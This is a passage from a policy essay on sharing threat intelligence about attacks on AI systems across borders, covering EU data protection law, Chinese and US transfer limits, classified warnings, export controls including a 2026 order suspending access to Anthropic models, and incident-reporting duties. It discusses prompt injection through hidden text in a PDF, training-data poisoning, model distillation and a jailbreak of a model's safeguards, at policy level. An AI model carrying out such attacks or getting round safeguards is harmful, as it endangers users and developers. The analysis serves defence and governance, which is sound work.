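Suppose a French AI developer closes an account that someone used to distil its model. Its security team wants to send an American competitor four items: the account's network address, the email address used to open it, a hash of a prompt the account sent repeatedly, and one full prompt.

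The developer needs a legal basis for sending the data. Asking the attacker for consent is impractical, so it will probably rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing its own reasons against the interests of the people in the data. Recital 49, in the GDPR's preamble, supports this by recognising processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security as a legitimate interest of public authorities, incident response teams, network operators and security providers.

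An AI developer is not clearly on that list. The recital also concerns attacks that compromise stored or transmitted personal data, which fits a prompt injection that leaks documents better than it fits distillation. The developer can still claim a legitimate interest without the recital. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, cite a 2014 opinion in which European data protection authorities listed IT and network security among the most common contexts for legitimate interests. But the developer would have to justify each item separately. It has a good argument for the two addresses, which the competitor can check against its own records. The full prompt is harder to justify. If it mentions somebody's health, legitimate interests are not enough, because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data except under listed conditions, none of which covers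 ordinary security work.

The developer also needs a legal basis for sending the data outside the EU. The simplest is the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets data flow freely to American companies that have signed up to its commitments. More than 3,700 organisations had done so by November 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. If the competitor is one of them, the framework covers the transfer.

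That framework may not last. The EU Court of Justice annulled two predecessors, the second in its *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, because of US surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies there. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without cause. The FTC enforces the framework, and EU treaty law requires data protection oversight to be independent. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called on the European Commission to withdraw its approval. In July the board of EU data protection authorities asked for a review. In November officials on both sides told a conference that the framework remained valid, while a French member of parliament, Philippe Latombe, was waiting for the court to rule on another challenge.

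Without the framework, the two developers could use standard contractual clauses, terms the Commission has approved for transfers. A Commission official told the same conference that the American ruling does not affect these clauses. But since *Schrems II*, companies using them have had to assess the destination country's law and add safeguards where it falls short. They can do this in advance for a regular partner, but if they need to share data with an unfamiliar competitor during an attack, they would hardly have time.

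Regulators have enforced the transfer rules over data as ordinary as network addresses. Swire and colleagues describe decisions in Austria and France against websites that used Google Analytics, on the ground that the service might send visitors' network addresses to the US. The Portuguese authority ordered a government agency to stop using the American security company Cloudflare. These decisions all predate the 2023 framework, so they better indicate what would happen if that framework ceased to apply than what the French developer risks today.

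### Does hashing take data outside the law?

The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

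The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) that coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and that the data may then not be personal for that recipient. Under the judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, this applies only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify the person by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The court rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that coded data always remain personal as long as somebody holds the key.

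The comments were still personal data for the SRB because it kept the key, so it should have told the commenters about Deloitte regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court noted that the regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

Applied to the packet, the ruling gives roughly these results:

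| Item | For the French sender | For the American recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Personal | Probably personal, since the recipient may find it in its own logs |
| Email address | Personal | Personal |
| Hashed prompt | Personal while the sender can link it to an account | Probably not personal, unless it matches a prompt on record |
| Full prompt | Personal | Depends on whether the text or other records identify someone |

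The hash is useful to the competitor only if it matches something. Without a match, the competitor learns almost nothing about anyone. A match identifies one of the competitor's own accounts, and the competitor can then probably identify the person, so it should be ready to treat the hash as personal data.

Hashing gives even less protection to a network address. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could hash all of them in about seven minutes and find the address that matches a hash it received. A prompt is much harder to guess if it is long and unusual, but not if it is a stock jailbreak copied from a web forum.

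The court also held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to their author because they express that person's thinking. Many prompts contain opinions, so a developer would struggle to argue that a chat log isn't about the person who typed the prompts.

The GDPR therefore still applies to a sender that hashes data if the sender can link the hash to an account. It is less clear how the transfer rules apply when data are personal for the sender but not for a recipient abroad. The board of data protection authorities had warned the court that a relative definition of personal data could let coded data leave the EU without restriction. A cautious company will assume that the transfer rules still apply.

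### Chinese and American limits

Chinese law makes the same packet harder to send. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has no general legitimate-interests basis, so a Chinese developer would need consent or another ground, such as a legal duty. Since 2017, operators of critical infrastructure have had to store personal and "important" data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Other companies need an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate for larger transfers. Rules from 2024 exempt a company that sends non-sensitive data about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year, which would cover a packet about one account. They also exempt emergency transfers needed to protect people's lives, health or property, but there is no general exemption for threat intelligence.

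The United States has no comparable general limit on exports of personal data, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that give China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. For combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as a network address with an account name, "bulk" means more than 100,000 US persons within 12 months. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would fall well below that threshold. The rule mainly bans sales, licences and similar commercial deals in data, so it may not affect a free warning to a Chinese developer.

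A company that sells threat intelligence in bulk would have more trouble. The rule covers even encrypted or coded data, so hashing a list wouldn't help, and it has no general exemption for cybersecurity. The company could apply for a licence, or argue that another federal law, such as the 2015 Sharing Act, authorises the exchange. The rule matters little for a warning sent from the US to France, but an American company that sells such data to a French one must bar the buyer by contract from passing it on to the listed countries.

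### What the research on localisation shows

Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, and several co-authors have made the most detailed case that limits on transfers weaken security. They study "hard" localisation, in which a country bans certain data from leaving its borders. None of the rules described above bans transfers of every kind of threat data.

Their 2023 draft contains a mathematical model of detection. An attacker works through a list of 100 million network addresses to find systems with an unpublished flaw, contacting only one a minute to avoid notice. A security company protects 100,000 of those systems, or one in a thousand, and detects the campaign as soon as the attacker contacts any of them. The probability of detection within *t* hours is

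P(t) = 1 − C(N − rt, K) ÷ C(N, K) ≈ 1 − (1 − K/N)^(rt),

where N is the number of addresses, K the number of protected systems, r the number of contacts per hour, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a.

With all 100,000 sensors, the company needs about 1,609 contacts, or 26.8 hours, for an 80 percent chance of detection. If localisation splits its network into two equal halves that cannot exchange data, each half needs about 3,218 contacts, or 53.6 hours. Swire and colleagues give 27 and 55 hours and conclude that average detection time more than doubles. Swire repeats this in a 2026 article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows*. Under the formula, the average doubles from 16.7 to 33.3 hours, so "more than" does not follow from the model, though the difference is trivial.

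More importantly, the model assumes that splitting the network removes no sensors but stops all warnings between the two halves. One half therefore still detects the attack after 16.7 hours on average, and the other takes another 33.3 hours on average to detect it. Most of that delay would disappear if the first half could send even a short description of the flaw, containing no personal data. The model is therefore a strong argument against cutting off warnings altogether, but a weaker one against limits on raw logs.

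In other respects the model may understate the harm. It assumes that a single contact is enough to recognise an attack, but analysts often have to combine faint signs from several countries. Small countries would also suffer far more than large ones. With one percent of the sensors and no outside help, a country would take about 69 days on average to recognise an attack.

The model fits attackers who probe widely, so it is a fair analogy for people who try the same jailbreak on many AI services. It hardly applies to a hidden instruction written for one bank's assistant, because that attacker would never contact most of the sensors.

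In the other well-known result, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo concluded that a ban on transferring personal data would impair 13 of the 14 groups of security controls in the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, an international standard. The exception was physical security. Under such a ban, for instance, a manager in one country could not review the access rights of staff in another, and investigators could not follow an intruder's account across the border. The 2023 draft also contains the figure "13 out of 14", but there it refers to the tactics in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour.

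The count measures how widely the effects would spread but not how large they would be, because a minor inconvenience and a serious loss of protection each add one to the total. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo assume a complete ban and do not assess which transfers current law prohibits. They acknowledge that a rule can harm security in one way and help it in another. A company that faces only one localising country could move its whole security team there, but this stops working once a second country adopts the same rule.

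Neither paper measures how often a transfer rule has delayed a warning. The closest they come to field evidence is a review of about 200 public comments on the EU authorities' draft guidance after *Schrems II*. Roughly a quarter of the comments raised concerns about localisation. The commenters were self-selected, and many wrote on behalf of industry groups.

Swire's 2026 article adds Cloud Security Alliance figures in which the average time attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025 and then to 20 hours. If those figures are right, a day's delay harms defenders far more than it used to, though the figures don't measure the effect of any law. Three of the 2023 draft's six authors work for CrowdStrike, which sells threat detection that depends on data from many countries.

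### Sharing less personal data

Companies can avoid some of these problems by leaving out data the recipient does not need. In the malicious PDF example, the German bank could send the hidden sentence without the loan applicant's name or income. This is easy because the attacker's text is separate from the customer's. If a user has written a jailbreak into a story about their own life, someone has to rewrite the prompt to remove the personal details, and the new wording may no longer match what other companies see.

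Companies can also share totals and patterns. A developer might report that 300 accounts at one hosting provider sent the same type of question between two and five in the morning, without naming any of the accounts. Aggregated data can still reveal more than the sender intends. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the official timings were stored on protected government networks. The app had inferred the timings from where and when vehicles stopped.

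Private set intersection is a more sophisticated method, which lets two companies find the entries that their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, both convert each account identifier into a number x by the same public rule. The French developer raises its numbers to a secret power a, the American raises its own to a secret power b, and they exchange the results. Each then applies its secret power to the numbers it has received. Since

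(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ,

an identifier on both lists produces the same final value, and the others look random. The companies use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from xᵃ to x.

This would suit email addresses, payment cards and network addresses. Like hash matching, it finds only exact matches. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses to find out what the other company holds, unless the two agree to limit the number of entries.

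Swire and Kennedy-Mayo mention two broader families of techniques: secure multi-party computation (which includes private set intersection) and homomorphic encryption (which allows calculations on encrypted data). They say even the most sophisticated organisations have made only limited use of these techniques. For now, most companies will have to rely on carefully editing the data they share and on good contracts.

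### Should there be an exception for security?

Swire and his co-authors want governments to add security exceptions to the transfer rules. The 2023 draft suggests either a general exception for cybersecurity or narrower ones for tasks such as incident response and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also propose an exception for passing a problem to experts abroad when local staff cannot solve it, provided this is necessary and proportionate. In 2026 Swire also asked governments not to add new limits and to consider an explicit safe harbour.

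EU law can treat the theft and the sharing of threat data inconsistently. If hackers steal a company's list of network addresses, the company may not have to report the breach, because the risk to individuals is low. But if the company deliberately sends the same list to a security team abroad, some regulators may treat the transfer as a violation of fundamental rights.

Privacy advocates have good reasons to resist a broad exception. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on data protection only if they are necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. An AI developer screens all its traffic for abuse, so it could describe almost any chat log as security data. Once the logs are in another country, that country's intelligence services may be able to demand them, and the people whose data they contain may have no independent authority to complain to. Someone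 whose hijacked account ends up on a shared list could lose access to several services at once without finding out why.

Swire and colleagues reply that most data shared for security would not interest foreign governments. That is plausible for lists of network addresses, but much less so for what people confide to a chatbot.

A narrower rule would address most concerns on both sides. It could cover addresses, account identifiers, hashes and edited attack text, if recipients use them only for defence, delete them after a fixed period and let people contest a listing. Full conversations would stay under the ordinary rules. The French developer could then send three of its four items immediately and edit the fourth before sending it.

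## State secrecy, export controls and distrust between countries

Governments classify much of what they know about attackers, so a company that relies on an intelligence agency for a warning may never learn that the warning exists. The French developer, by contrast, can read the data protection rules before it sends anything. Governments also restrict what companies may give to foreigners.

### How a classified warning gets lost

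Suppose a British intelligence service intercepts messages in which a foreign group plans to poison the training data of an American AI developer. The messages name the code repositories the group will use. The service sends a report to an American agency.

The service keeps the report secret mainly to protect its source. If the group learned that someone was reading its messages, it would change how it communicates. The British therefore attach originator control, so the Americans may not pass the report to anyone else without British consent.

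The American agency wants to warn the developer. To read a classified US document, a person must have a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, and must need the contents for their work. Many of the developer's engineers are foreign and generally can't get a clearance. The developer's head of security might have one, but isn't allowed to share the contents with uncleared engineers. The head of security could therefore know about the plan but be unable to tell the data team which repositories to exclude.

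The agency can instead write a version for readers without security clearance, which American officials call a tear line. Its analysts remove anything that could reveal the source, and the repository names could do so. The draft then goes to London for approval. The developer can't act on a final text that says only that foreign groups may try to poison training data. Even if the names stay in, the developer may collect the poisoned files before the text is approved if approval takes three weeks.

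A German developer might train on the same repositories, but the American company can't forward even a good warning to it unless the British service agreed to that too. Each new recipient requires another request to the originator, which may never have heard of that company. But without originator control, the British service might not have shared the report at all.

Outsiders can't count how many warnings end this way. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities to stay "locked behind highly classified walls". Hersman thinks the problem is worse for biological threats than for cyberattacks, where organisations already have routines for exchanging unclassified information. Gekker and colleagues want personnel vetting adapted to the work of AI developers. That would let more engineers read the report, but the UK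 government could still refuse to release it.

### Trade secrets and tests of unreleased models

Companies also have legal reasons for secrecy. American and EU law protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that explains its filters to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement could permanently lose that protection.

Confidentiality can also limit what AI security institutes share. To test a model before release, an institute needs access that outsiders don't have, and a developer that grants this access voluntarily can ask for confidentiality in return. In the United States, officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

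An institute could therefore find that one attack works on unreleased models from two developers and be unable to tell either about the other's model. It could still report to each developer on its own model, but neither would learn that the weakness is shared and so probably comes from a common training method rather than one company's mistake. Developers might also stop giving early access to an institute that disclosed too much.

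### When information counts as an export

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the statutory definition of technology, which includes information "in tangible or intangible form" necessary to develop, produce or use a product. An engineer can export such information by email or on a call. Under the "deemed export" rule, explaining it to a foreign colleague in a California office also counts as an export.

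Export controls leave room for some warnings. They generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added controls on "intrusion software", meaning tools that defeat a computer's protections. Security researchers objected that they might now need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. In 2017 the group exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, if it goes to those responsible for the repair. A French developer that has to fix its own model fits this exemption well, but it is less clear whether a Kenyan hospital that only wants to know what to look for does.

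### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It then released Mythos 5, also for selected users, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for the public.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either newer model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

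Mayer Brown reports that the order came after a US company told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the model's cyber capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. It concluded that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

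Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak. But if the government was right about the danger, the missing details mattered even more, because the company that could repair the model had to guess which report the officials meant. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5, so the order apparently still kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the model that needed repair. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic had added classifiers (filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs) to block the jailbreak.

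Mayer Brown considers the legal basis new in two respects. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubt the department already has that power. On 23 June the start-up Legion, whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued to overturn the order, SC Media UK reports.

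S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A review would have given officials who work with allied cyber defenders a chance to object.

The order's published terms did not forbid anyone from describing the jailbreak to a foreigner. The order still harmed sharing indirectly, because defenders who cannot use a model cannot verify warnings about it.

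### Who lost access, and who had it early

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban covered foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. It says such restrictions also shut out AI safety institutes outside the US. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American.

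The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) includes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those that the order cut off. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* had reported shortly before that the two sides were still negotiating secure access, so ENISA may have lost only an offer of access.

Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which suggests that organisations using the older Mythos Preview could keep it. WireByte's *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) reports that the security firms Dragos and Cisco kept their access. Both are American, and it is less clear whether foreign users of the preview kept theirs.

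Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 American launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. In mid-April the company planned to add British banks within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Japan's three largest banks were due to follow in May. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* describes the users until then as American, apart from a handful in Europe.

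On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, without naming the countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* passes on a list from the Financial Times:

- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which belong with the US to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
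- India, Japan and South Korea

The list does not include China or any African or Latin American country. The Next Web describes Beijing as worried about a powerful American model that it cannot legally use.

Countries outside the list still benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, and many partners maintain code that organisations around the world rely on. The Kenyan hospital would benefit from a repair to a common operating system, but a flaw in a patient records system that only Kenyan hospitals use would probably go unexamined. More access would not automatically solve this, because partners have already found over 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic says checking and repairing them now takes longer than finding them.

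Lifting the order did not restore equal access. A government institute that depends on voluntary access can lose it without any export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says the UK's AI Security Institute did not get the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations did. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch.

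### Flaws that states learn about first

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products, hardware or software, to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid people to share details of an undisclosed vulnerability with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

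A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in an American AI product could therefore report it to the developer, but not to a British institute or a French developer whose product had the same flaw. The rules deal with ordinary products and don't obviously cover jailbreaks, though a cautious researcher would assume they might.

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Western critics suspect that Chinese intelligence services use reports made to the ministry to attack others before a repair is ready. The two-day reporting deadline makes this possible, since most repairs take longer.

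American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret too. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement against the danger to everyone who uses the product. The current charter, which the White House published in 2017, favours disclosure but lets the agencies keep a flaw secret. Agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can also limit what they disclose. The danger to users had become clear earlier that year, when a Windows exploit that the National Security Agency had reportedly kept for years leaked and became part of the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals.

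The Chinese rule is broader because it requires private companies to report the flaws they find, while the American procedure covers flaws that the government holds. But foreign defenders have reason to distrust both states, since each may know about an unrepaired flaw and not disclose it.

### A warning from an American firm to Tencent

A private company can sometimes avoid the distrust between countries by reporting a flaw directly to whoever can fix it. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes how the American security firm used AI to find a flaw in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. An attacker could take over an account by calling it, even if nobody answered, and then use that account to call the victim's friends. Calif estimates that a worm built this way could have reached more than a billion phones or accounts.

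Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner, on 24 July 2026. Calif's WeChat accounts were blocked from 25 July until 28 July. By 28 August, Calif had confirmed that Tencent's servers were stopping the attack for all users. Calif did not send its full technical analysis and working attack code until 3 September. It published the story five days later without the technical details. Tencent thanked the researchers and said it had no evidence of any real attack, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

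The news site Semafor covered the discovery on the day Calif published it, in *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool* (Capelouto, 2026). *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026), a follow-up published the next day, quoted Samm Sacks, a specialist in US-China technology policy, who said the episode showed that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders".

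The case was unusually easy because the flaw was in Tencent's own product and Tencent could protect every user from its servers. When a prompt injection works on models from five developers in three countries, there is no single company to report it to. The Tencent case still carried a risk, because China's reporting rule would ordinarily have required Tencent to tell the ministry about the flaw within two days, about a month before users were safe. Calif limited that risk, intentionally or not, by sending the working code after the repair.

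### Tracing threat intelligence from vendor to vendor

Most threat intelligence passes from finders to manufacturers through security vendors, which analyse suspicious files and sell or give away the results. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, measured how well this works by sending 30 vendors harmless files that looked malicious.

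The team, from Georgia Tech, built each file to contact a unique internet address when run. The file also left behind a copy of itself with a record of that run. If another vendor received and ran the copy, the copy contacted a new address containing the history so far. The researchers could follow a file through up to five such steps. They could also tell whether a vendor had received the file or only the address, because a vendor with only the address would look it up without running anything.

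Vendors ran 20 of the 30 files, almost always within half an hour. But only 17 percent of the vendors shared what they extracted, and some of them took hours or days to do so, which meant others took up to 20 percent longer to block the threat. When intelligence spread, someone almost always acted against the threat.

Sharing also depended heavily on a few hubs. The team recorded 1,033 runs, and 507 of them resulted from uploading one file to one platform. Those runs came from networks in dozens of countries, so threat data can travel widely once it reaches a hub. A government that banned such a hub could cut its own defenders off from much of the exchange, although the study did not test any ban. The study also covered only vendors that accept free uploads, and it tested sharing of ordinary malware, not attacks on AI.

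Such bans are a real possibility. Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) cites reports that China told companies in January 2026 to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms because it feared the software could send confidential data abroad. The United States had already banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

The Internet Governance Project proposes a way around this, building on the Georgia Tech study. Each piece of threat intelligence would carry a provenance record of where and when someone first saw the threat, how they analysed it and who confirmed the result. Every company that handled the data would add a signed entry, linked cryptographically to the one before, so that nobody could delete or reorder entries unnoticed. A company barred from using a foreign vendor's software could then accept that vendor's finding if the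 record showed that a domestic firm had repeated the analysis. The record would also show when vendors that seem to agree have all copied one original result.

A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has altered it, but a vendor under government pressure could sign a false entry. The proposal also does little about China's stated fear that installed software will send data out of the country, because it addresses the quality of data coming in. The project admits that it has not worked out who would run such a system. It used an AI model to sketch the technical design, which it calls rough brainstorming.

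For attacks on AI, knowing where information came from would help most with indicators such as network addresses, because a company can't easily check that an address belongs to an attacker. It can test a jailbreak on its own model, whichever country the description came from.

### What is worth withholding

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for ordinary software in one respect. A software flaw usually has a repair, and describing the flaw does little harm once users have installed it. A jailbreak may never have such a repair. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a published technique could help attackers for a long time. A hostile intelligence service can also probably build an attack from a short hint faster than a hospital can use the hint to defend itself. Calif took about two days to find the WeChat flaw and write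 its first working attack.

Attackers read what defenders disclose. Galloway and colleagues found more than 800 files uploaded within 90 days that contained addresses or links belonging to known analysis systems. Malware can use such a list to detect that a vendor is examining it and hide its malicious behaviour.

But secrecy helps only while attackers can't find the same thing themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes a letter to Lutnick that Stamos, a security expert, helped to organise. The letter argued that Mythos-class models are good but not uniquely good at finding flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026. Withholding can give defenders that much time, provided they get enough information to use it.

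Of the five kinds of knowledge, the argument applies most strongly to detailed attack techniques that have no defence and to test results for a model that has not been repaired. A list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards is nearly a finished attack plan. The developer of the affected model still needs the full details, and in June 2026 the developer complained of not having them.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for indicators, such as an address used in an attack. The attacker already knows the address, so sharing it with a defender gives away little unless it could only have come from a secret source. An address can also become useless during a release review that takes weeks. An incident report can usually leave out the exact prompt and still explain how staff noticed the attack. For defensive methods, the argument justifies withholding only the exact settings.

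Developers in rival countries could still share some information about attacks. An American developer could send a Chinese one the addresses behind an attack on both companies without giving the Chinese government much it could misuse. Sharing an attack technique is riskier, because the Chinese company might have to report it to the ministry. If the technique works on the Chinese company's own model, the American developer could do roughly what Calif did, describing the weakness first and sending a working attack only after the weakness is repaired.

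## Incident reports owed to different regulators

Calif told Tencent about the WeChat flaw voluntarily, but laws on AI, cybersecurity and data protection require many organisations to report certain incidents. These duties can overcome a company's reluctance to admit that an attack succeeded. But most of the laws require the report to go to one authority, which often has no duty to warn other organisations at risk.

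Authorities read incident reports for the information their own work requires. When hidden text makes an AI office assistant leak a customer's file, the data protection authority needs to know whose data leaked and whether the company has told those people. It has little use for the hidden text, so its report form may have no field for it. Professional secrecy also limits what its staff may say about a company. An official who realises that the same text would work on other companies' assistants may therefore lack both the text and permission to pass it on.

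California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, places especially tight limits on who can see incident reports. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and even the versions sent to the governor and legislators may leave out what a company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The statute lets the office share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention other developers. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names, from which a developer trying to protect its own models would learn only that an incident had happened at some company months earlier.

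### Who has to report what

The table compares the main duties in the EU and the United States. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for the risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality and onward sharing | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets but may exchange information and issue warnings | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
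| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | As above; the authority must also tell the Commission | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident at an organisation the directive covers | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month | National incident response team or authority | It informs other affected countries and ENISA where appropriate, and protects commercial interests | Yes, through national laws |
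| DORA, Article 19 | Major computer-related incident at a financial entity | 4 hours after the entity classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices | Financial supervisor | Professional secrecy; the supervisor informs EU financial authorities and NIS2 bodies | Since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Actively exploited flaw in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | The team informs its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but may delay this on security grounds | Since 11 September 2026 |
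| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority | Professional secrecy; sharing mainly with other data protection authorities | Since 2018 |
| California's SB 53 | Model theft or loss of control that injures or kills someone; catastrophic harm; certain dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law; may go to the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government | Since January 2026 |
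| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records law; no routine channel to other states | From 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from public records law; CISA informs federal agencies and can send others anonymised warnings | Not until CISA's final rule takes effect |

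Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 but left CISA to define who must report. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline to finish it.

The AI Act's two duties follow different timetables. As Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but providers of models launched before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's July 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These requirements determine which systems count as high-risk, so the reporting duty in Article 73 depends on them.

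Both articles define a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes reports under Article 55, for which the Commission published a separate template. So even under one law, reports about the same attack could go to different offices on different forms.

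The American state laws set a high threshold for reporting. New York's act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result. If a hostile state copied a frontier model's weights, the developer might therefore not have to report it to California or New York.

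### The same hidden sentence in four organisations

Suppose the hidden sentence in the malicious PDF leaks documents at the German bank, at the Kenyan hospital and at a hospital in Munich.

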